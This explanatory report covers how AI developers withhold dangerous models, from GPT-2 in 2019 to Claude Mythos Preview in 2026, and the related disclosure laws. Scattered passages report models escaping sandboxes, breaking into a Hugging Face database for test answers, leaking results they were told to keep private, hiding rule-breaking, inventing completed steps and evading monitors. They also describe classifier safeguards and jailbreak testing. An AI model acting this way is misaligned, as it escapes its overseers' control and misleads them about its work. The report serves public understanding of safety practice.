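# Private handling or public announcement when an AI model is judged too dangerous to release

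## What a developer decides when it withholds a dangerous model

Developers of advanced AI test each new model before they release it. Sometimes the tests reveal a dangerous capability, one that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused the model or the developer lost control of it. Examples include finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Many such capabilities are dual-use, since whoever finds a software flaw first can exploit it or repair it. A developer may respond by withholding the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares these two cases. The practice is no longer rare. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a note on an article in TIME, lists GPT-Rosalind beside Mythos among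 the models whose makers restrict their use.

A developer that withholds a dangerous model has to decide on access, meaning who may run the model. It also has to decide on disclosure, meaning whom to tell that the model exists, what it can do and why it hasn't been released. People easily confuse the two decisions because most cases reported in newspapers involve a company that withheld a model and also said so.

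*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system that draws on interviews with 66 experts, separates disclosure from access for a practical reason. The people who defend computer networks or public health need time to prepare before anyone exploits a new capability. They have that time only if malicious actors do not yet know that the capability is available or cannot get hold of a system that has it. A developer that guards its model well can therefore talk about it more freely than one whose model is already on sale or whose security is poor.

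### Four combinations of access and disclosure

A developer can release a model to everyone, restrict it to vetted users, keep it for its own work (internal deployment) or switch it off. A withheld model is often still running. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 supports this. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, two OpenAI models without the usual guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face,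 a company that hosts AI tools, to look for the answers to the test.

Each setting of access can go with openness or with silence, and recent cases illustrate all four combinations.

OpenAI publicly announced on 28 September 2026 that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described the decision as a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) described it as a cancellation. The problem was more the model's conduct than any single skill. It did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report accurately on what it had done.

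Earlier that year OpenAI had withheld a model and kept the reason private. The company had told the unreleased model to keep some test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI stopped using the model internally, improved its safeguards and then resumed using it. According to Transformer, the public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The case is an imperfect example of private handling because OpenAI had publicised the model's mathematical results in the meantime, so people outside the company knew the model existed.

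GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, was already in public use when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, published worrying results about it. As AFP reported, the institute found that in simulations the model spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two of its predecessors.

In the remaining combination, a developer sells a model openly without making its hazards public. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without its own system card, a document that reports a model's capabilities, tests and risks. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the omission but said that the Pro version was probably GPT-5.4 Thinking, which did have a card, with more computing power spent on each question. The post also considered a catastrophe highly unlikely. A year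 earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised governments, Fortune (2025) reported. Neither case establishes that a dangerous model went on sale, but in both, users could run the system before they could read the developer's full account of its risks.

### The range of audiences

Disclosure also comes in degrees. A developer can tell its own staff, a government body, the organisations able to repair the harm, rival developers, the public in outline, or the public in technical detail. Private handling means telling only some or all of the first four audiences and publishing nothing for the time being, while a public announcement tells everyone. A developer need not inform the audiences in this order, but it cannot take back what it has disclosed.

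When only the developer's staff know a model is dangerous, they can halt training, cut off internal users and tighten security around the model's weights, the numerical values a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Attackers learn nothing unless someone leaks or spies. But the staff cannot patch another company's browser or strengthen a power grid's defenses.

Telling a government body about the model, which several laws now partly require, brings in powers that no company has. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists some of them. Officials can order tests of other models of similar scale to see whether the capability is widespread, press the developer to guard the model better, warn allied governments and tighten export controls. Governments can also supply skilled testers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta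 Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their safety filters. The government testers found several ways round the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. But telling a government also gives spies more people to target, and the government may use the information for its own purposes. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* points out that the United States has long hoarded zero-days, software flaws that the makers do not know about and have not fixed, to use against adversaries.

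A developer helps defence most directly by telling the organisations that can reduce the danger. For a hacking capability, these are the makers of the affected software; for a biological one, they include the companies that synthesise DNA to order and can screen out dangerous requests. Developers often combine this step with restricted access, so that these organisations can run the model on their own systems. But according to Just Security, weeks to months have typically passed between the release of a patch and its installation, so a head start of a few days would achieve little. Each additional organisation also increases the risk of a leak.

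A less obvious reason to share a warning is that a rival developer may be about to build the same capability without recognising it. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for instance to design tests or improve safeguards. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that members have since shared information of the kinds covered. A warned rival can check its own models before releasing them, but its researchers will still know that the capability is within reach, despite the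 limits on use. Developers outside the six, including every Chinese developer, receive no warnings through this channel.

A public statement that a capability exists reaches people no developer would have thought to notify, such as a technician at a small hospital, a volunteer who maintains widely used code, or a foreign ministry. They can speed up their repairs, and legislators and journalists can start asking questions. But a bare warning gives them little to act on. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* quotes the American congressman Ted Lieu as saying that fear of advanced models was not enough to legislate on and that he would need to know what the threat was. A public statement also tells attackers that the capability is real.

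Publishing the technical details lets outside researchers repeat the tests, challenge the claim and build defences, but it also gives attackers anything in them they can use. Several proposals therefore offer different audiences different amounts of detail. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) favoured sharing general insights about risks widely and reserving specific scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. Charnock and colleagues propose summaries for the public and fuller accounts for regulators and trusted third parties, with some facts released to the public after a short delay. These arrangements resemble coordinated disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw first reports it to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time.

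### Information hazards

Attackers gain more or less from the public steps depending on the kind of information that gets out. Much of the debate uses vocabulary from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2011). An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's types matter most here.

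A data hazard is a risk created by spreading specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, such data include the weights of a dangerous model and working attack code that a model has written. Test methods can also qualify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system may be sensitive to share.

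An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without specifics. Bostrom writes that the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that demonstrating something is possible makes imitation more likely. The AI equivalent is a one-sentence announcement that a general-purpose language model can find and exploit zero-days without human help. A competent team can learn from that announcement, even if it includes no code, that an expensive project is likely to succeed.

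An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has an enormous number of methods to choose from, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search. Suppose a developer mentions that its withheld model did best against old, unmaintained software in office routers. Security specialists already knew that such software was weak, but hackers who read the remark learn to aim the other models they already have at it.

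A developer who announces a capability but withholds the technical detail reduces the data hazard, while the idea hazard and perhaps the attention hazard remain. Silence is also risky, because Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. An adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable and look harder. Bostrom catalogued the harms but expressly declined to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his typology cannot by itself settle what a developer should do.

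Withholding information doesn't work indefinitely either. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so a growing number of groups can build the capability themselves. Secrecy gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

### How a developer judges a model dangerous

All of this assumes that the developer knows what its model can do. Most large developers have published a safety framework, which sets out how they will test models and what they will do if one reaches a risk threshold. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The thresholds cover abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

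The simplest tests are sets of questions with fixed answers. Experts add open-ended assessments, and testers compare the model's scores with those of people and other models. Developers differ widely in how much detail they publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer's entry on biological, radiological and nuclear risks gives numerical results with such comparisons, while another's records only that experts had tested the model.

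Trials with people come closer to measuring what matters, which is how much a model adds to what someone could do without it. Jackson and colleagues describe studies in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted use of a model, so that researchers can measure how much their abilities improve. Developers also need to test a model with and without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* explains that testing without safeguards shows the worst case, while testing with them shows whether the safeguards work. Most companies report only one of these tests. Outside testers, such as METR and the government institutes, can then look for what the developer missed.

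Test results are better evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network clearly can do so, but if it fails, the testers may have asked in the wrong way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Scores also depend on how a model is run. OpenAI gave the Pro version of GPT-5 its own biology tests because extra computing power can raise performance and the model was already near a risk threshold. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro did markedly better on a biology benchmark than the cheaper version, a difference found by accident.

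Forecasting harm from a capability adds more uncertainty. Engineers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that developers worry about have not happened. Jackson and colleagues note that with so little data, small changes in the assumptions can produce large changes in the estimate. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli approved of the decision but said, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that outsiders could not tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm. Developers also have an interest in how their models are judged. Mint observed that Anthropic had built Mythos, run the tests and stood to benefit if people thought the model brilliant, but judged the warning credible, partly because competitors had joined the effort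 to repair the flaws.

Outsiders need the details of a developer's tests to tell a real danger from a mistaken or self-serving alarm, but those details are the most hazardous to publish. Some people favour private handling among the few who must act. Others favour a public announcement because they think everyone exposed to a danger should hear of it. A third group wants developers to report to an outside body, which would check the finding and decide who else needs to know. Much of the disagreement is over three factual questions: whether public warnings cause panic or disbelief, whether an announcement speeds up rivals, and whether private handling stays private and can be checked.

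## Two models announced and withheld: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a short opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's blog post *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced both the model and the decision to withhold it. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training code and dataset, but released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it.

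OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It had little direct evidence that they would. Its post showed hand-picked samples but included no experiment on whether readers believed the text. OpenAI wrote that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do poorly on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water. It called the decision to withhold the full model "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The Decoder attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the post.

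OpenAI also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, but argued that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to debate what to publish. In the post, the company cited biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long argued about how to publish work that others could misuse. It urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of such systems, and promised to discuss its strategy in public again after six months.

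In May 2019 OpenAI replaced the simple refusal with two arrangements. Under staged release, it would publish larger and larger versions of the model, pausing after each to see how people used it. It would also share the unreleased versions with selected partners in AI and security research. OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and gave partners the 762-million version and the full model. It judged the 345-million version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and believed that many others could already train something similar. To help researchers build detectors, it also published about 250,000 samples of text from each size of model.

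The promised review came in August, together with a version of 774 million parameters (OpenAI had slightly revised its counts since May). By then, four universities and institutes were studying the models. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. In one group of readers, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. The researchers had a person choose among the model's outputs, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects a person working with the model rather than the model alone.

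Detecting synthetic text was also hard. OpenAI reported that the best automatic detectors had accuracy in the low to mid 90s, in percent, whereas a practical system would need 99.9% or more. The gap matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose one post in a hundred comes from a model and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones but also flag 495 written by people.

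These results about what people could do with GPT-2 made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models in general. It still planned to publish the full model within a few months unless partners found something alarming or someone misused the 774-million-parameter version. By then the company had spoken to more than five groups that had made their own copies. It released the full model in November 2019, about nine months after the announcement. According to The Decoder, the feared harms had not occurred, probably in part because alternatives were already available.

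### Why developers turned to securing models before release

Staged release did not become normal practice. Over the following years, according to The Decoder, the industry instead secured its models and then released them. Developers attacked their own models before launch to find weaknesses (red teaming), trained them to refuse harmful requests, paid outsiders to report flaws and published system cards. The reasoning was that a company could responsibly sell a model it had thoroughly tested and fitted with safeguards.

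After GPT-2, developers had some reason to doubt that withholding a model was worthwhile. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that a staged release was not particularly useful for work that was so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. Offering models through an online service gave developers another reason. OpenAI had released GPT-2 as files that anyone could download, and it could not recall them. It offered GPT-3 through an online service, which kept the weights on machines it controlled. A developer that sells a model this way can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users, which makes release easier to reverse. Other companies accepted less control, including Meta, which gave up most of it by releasing its LLaMA models openly.

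Three of the seven people who signed the original GPT-2 post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, which became one of the main promoters of testing and safeguards before release. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that in 2026 Anthropic became the first large developer since OpenAI to hold back a major language model from general release for fear of its effect on society.

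### Six weeks of internal use before the Mythos announcement

Anthropic had normally let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, however, the company saw signs of unusually strong general abilities and worried that the model might damage Anthropic's systems from inside. It therefore added a 24-hour period, described in its *System Card* (2026), when only a small group could use the first working version. During that time, nobody could run it in tools such as Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, where a model can change files and run commands.

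During that day a team of specialists ran about a dozen quick checks of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acted as its developers intended. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. Security staff urged it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. The team found no sign that the model consistently pursued its own aims, but did find that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side-tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not completed. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February.

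The review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model. In one later test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of an isolated computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In a few other cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed its training in response. It acknowledged that it had not understood the level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

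Anthropic gave several reasons for the failure. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests could not imitate well. A small group of testers could not try as many kinds of work as the whole staff would. The short deadline also led testers to focus on the most blatant faults. The company still thought the exercise was worth repeating, with rehearsals on earlier versions.

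Several outside groups learned about the model before the public did. Government bodies tested it, as did METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Many of the companies later named as partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic was discussing its hacking abilities with American officials. The company also reported flaws to the affected software's maintainers. Fortune magazine had obtained a draft of the announcement in March.

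### Project Glasswing and the reasons for restricting access

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, six weeks after internal use began, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted-access programme it launched the same day. The eleven launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

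Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It gave another $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source security, because volunteers maintain much of that software and cannot easily pay for security work. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

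Anthropic monitored what partners did with the model but did not block their requests. A defender who wants to know how serious a flaw is may need to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a system. The company planned to block most requests for exploits in models sold to the public, where it could not vet each user.

Anthropic said it restricted access mainly because the model's hacking skills were dual-use and could speed up attacks if everyone had them. The model's ability to write exploits was a particular concern. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn separate flaws into components of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. Anthropic also expected other developers to reach the same level before long, perhaps including some that would be less careful, and wanted defenders to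 have started their repairs by then.

A footnote in the system card states that Anthropic's decision to restrict the model because of its hacking skills did not follow from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, the company had assessed the model's potential to help make chemical and biological weapons, to act against its developers' intentions and to automate research. Although the model was much more capable than any it had assessed before, the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, so the policy did not require the restriction.

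Caution may not have been the only motive. The draft that Fortune obtained described the model as very expensive for Anthropic to run. Partners who had used up their credits would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. Anthropic was also already short of computing capacity, and Understanding AI suggested that a limited release would ease that shortage and keep rivals from studying a model that put Anthropic ahead. However, Google and Microsoft, both competitors, were among the organisations that received access. Withholding the model was convenient for Anthropic, but that does not establish why it did so.

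### The evidence for Mythos and what Anthropic left out

Anthropic published much more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), a technical post published on the day of the announcement, gives the details. The best-known result involved a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the web browser Firefox and that Mozilla fixed in version 148. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in 250 trials, a success rate of 72%.

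The comparison shows a large gain in skill, but it overstates the threat to Firefox users. The researchers had removed the browser's sandbox, which confines an attack to one part of the program, so the exploits could not by themselves have taken over a user's computer. Nearly all the successful exploits also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the model still did better than its predecessors but, as Understanding AI noted, generally made only partial progress.

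Other tests had the model look for software flaws that nobody had yet reported. The researchers gave it a program's source code, no internet access, and a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

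The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought an attacker would have trouble exploiting it. They were more worried by the model's findings in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. The model combined several kernel flaws so that an ordinary user could gain complete control of a machine.

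The model made this kind of skill available to non-experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The company had not set out to teach the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any developer making similar improvements could unintentionally produce a model with similar hacking skills.

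Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws in all, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It hired security experts to check the model's severity ratings in 198 of the reports. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Outside testers found some limits to the model's abilities. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported, for example, that UK AISI found the model better than its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably.

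Most of the flaws stayed secret because more than 99% were still unrepaired on 7 April. Carlini and colleagues described only a few in detail and sometimes did not even name the software. For some of the others they published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the string, and Anthropic could not later produce a different document with the same string. The company promised to publish each document once the flaw had been repaired, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

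This method let Anthropic commit to a finding without helping attackers, but readers had to wait to check it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash proves only that a file exists, and that the file could be empty. Outsiders could examine the repaired flaws immediately, but for the thousands of others they had to trust the company and the experts it had hired.

Anthropic also withheld part of its explanation for the model's progress. In the system card, it attributed the jump in ability to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development. It did not describe those advances because it considered the research details sensitive. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. External reviewers received more detail.

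### Why Anthropic published a system card for a model it did not sell

The Claude Mythos Preview system card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available. Anthropic wrote that it was "important to document and learn about the model" while developing its next generation of widely available models and their safeguards. The company applied the standards of a full public release and even tested how the model handled ordinary conversations, although few people would use it for them.

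The technical post was more practical. Carlini and colleagues wanted the security industry to begin preparing, and ended with advice for people who had no access to Mythos. They recommended searching for flaws with models already on sale, installing repairs faster and planning for old software that nobody maintains. They stressed speed because Mythos Preview could use the public notice of a repaired flaw to build an attack on computers that had not yet installed the repair, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. An organisation outside Glasswing could therefore benefit from the announcement without using the model, if it heard the warning and had the staff to act on it.

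### From restricted access to Fable 5 and three tiers

By early June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, identified checking and repairing the flaws as the new bottleneck and predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic said it could not yet release its own model to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had good enough safeguards.

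One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor to Mythos Preview with comparable or somewhat greater abilities, to the general public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

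Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into a rival system, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any subject, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

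Anthropic said that it had been improving the safeguards for months and now considered them robust enough. That is hard to reconcile with its statement of the week before, but Anthropic may have applied different standards in the two announcements. On 2 June, the company was looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise. The safeguards on Fable 5 were strong partly because they were imprecise, and Anthropic conceded that they would block some harmless work, including most biology.

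Anthropic suspended both models in June after a US export directive, and later restored them. During the rest of the year it gave more defenders access to the capabilities it had blocked in Fable 5. On 21 August it began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that someone who receives only a list of flaws and repairs has much less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack than someone who can talk to it directly. The company also offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software.

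On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) described the three tiers of access that Anthropic set up. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming flaws, and is open to security teams, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test, and only organisations may apply. Specialized Access is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government review applicants for this tier together, and existing Glasswing members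 moved into it.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten hacking challenges, with five attempts at each challenge per level of access. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. Red Team Access therefore gives an organisation most of what a capable attacker would want, so the scheme depends heavily on Anthropic's vetting of applicants.

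Between April and July, the Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the figures came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figures do not include how many flaws the partners had repaired.

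Anthropic still restricts access to the Mythos line. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the later model of that name as available only to organisations that have passed Anthropic's checks.

### The two cases compared

OpenAI and Anthropic informed people in a different order. OpenAI showed drafts of its post to a few outsiders, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the law professor Ryan Calo, then announced GPT-2 publicly, and only afterwards arranged for partners to study the larger models. Anthropic brought in its partners first, so they could start fixing software flaws before the public, or most attackers, knew what the model could do. The difference is partly due to the dangers involved, since a software company can fix a flaw once it knows where to look, but in 2019 there was no similar fix for the public's readiness to believe false news articles.

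The times to general release are not directly comparable. OpenAI eventually published the model it had withheld, in a form anyone could download and alter. Anthropic released a successor, kept its weights private and blocked the abilities it was most concerned about.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence offered at the announcement | Hand-picked samples of text, benchmark scores and a technical paper | Exploit counts, detailed accounts of repaired flaws, outside tests and hashes of some unrepaired flaws |
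| Who had access at first | OpenAI had the full model; the public had a much smaller version | Anthropic's staff, eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| Who learned of it first | A few readers of drafts, then the public | Staff, outside testers, partners, affected software makers and US officials |
| Time from announcement to general release | About nine months, for the full model | Nine weeks, for a successor with safeguards |

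## What developers must disclose, to whom and when

A developer that withholds a model after finding a dangerous capability in it rarely has a legal duty to tell the public. In California, a large developer must send a state office a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using the model in-house. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The US federal government also asks to see some models early, but developers may decline. A developer that switches a model off after testing it may not have to report anything to anyone.

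### California's public and confidential reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations). Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews that risk before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework describes procedures, so it does not report test results for particular models.

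A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes doing so mainly for development or evaluation. A developer that limits a model to its own staff and a few testers therefore does not have to publish a report.

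Giving the Glasswing partners restricted access to Mythos Preview seems to fit the definition of deployment, even though the public could not use the model. If the model's training exceeded the computing threshold, the law probably required Anthropic to publish the system card it released on 7 April. Whether Anthropic should have published a report earlier, when the first partners received the model, would depend on whether they were mainly evaluating it or securing their software.

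A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The act doesn't require the office to respond and gives it no power to stop the developer from using the model. Three months is also long compared with the pace of events. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, a period short enough to fit between two quarterly summaries.

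Incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognises four such incidents:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
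- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Discovering in a test that a model can break into computers does not count as one of these incidents. Incident reports are also confidential, although the office or the state's Attorney General may pass them to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the office will also give the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines information about the incidents without naming the companies.

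These rules allow a developer to stay silent about a danger, but the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The act also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Journalists are not on that list. A large developer that breaks these disclosure rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

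### Shorter deadlines in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions, including the computing threshold and the four kinds of incident. Disclosures go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

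A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. Both kinds of report are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

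New York also requires large developers to register by filing a statement of their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office will therefore know whom to contact, but the act does not require the statement to describe what a developer's models can do.

Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's final text applies the 2028 date to the published framework and the audits, but not to incident reports or internal-use summaries. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management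 agency and Attorney General. They must also send the agency confidential summaries of internal-use risk on the same quarterly pattern as in California.

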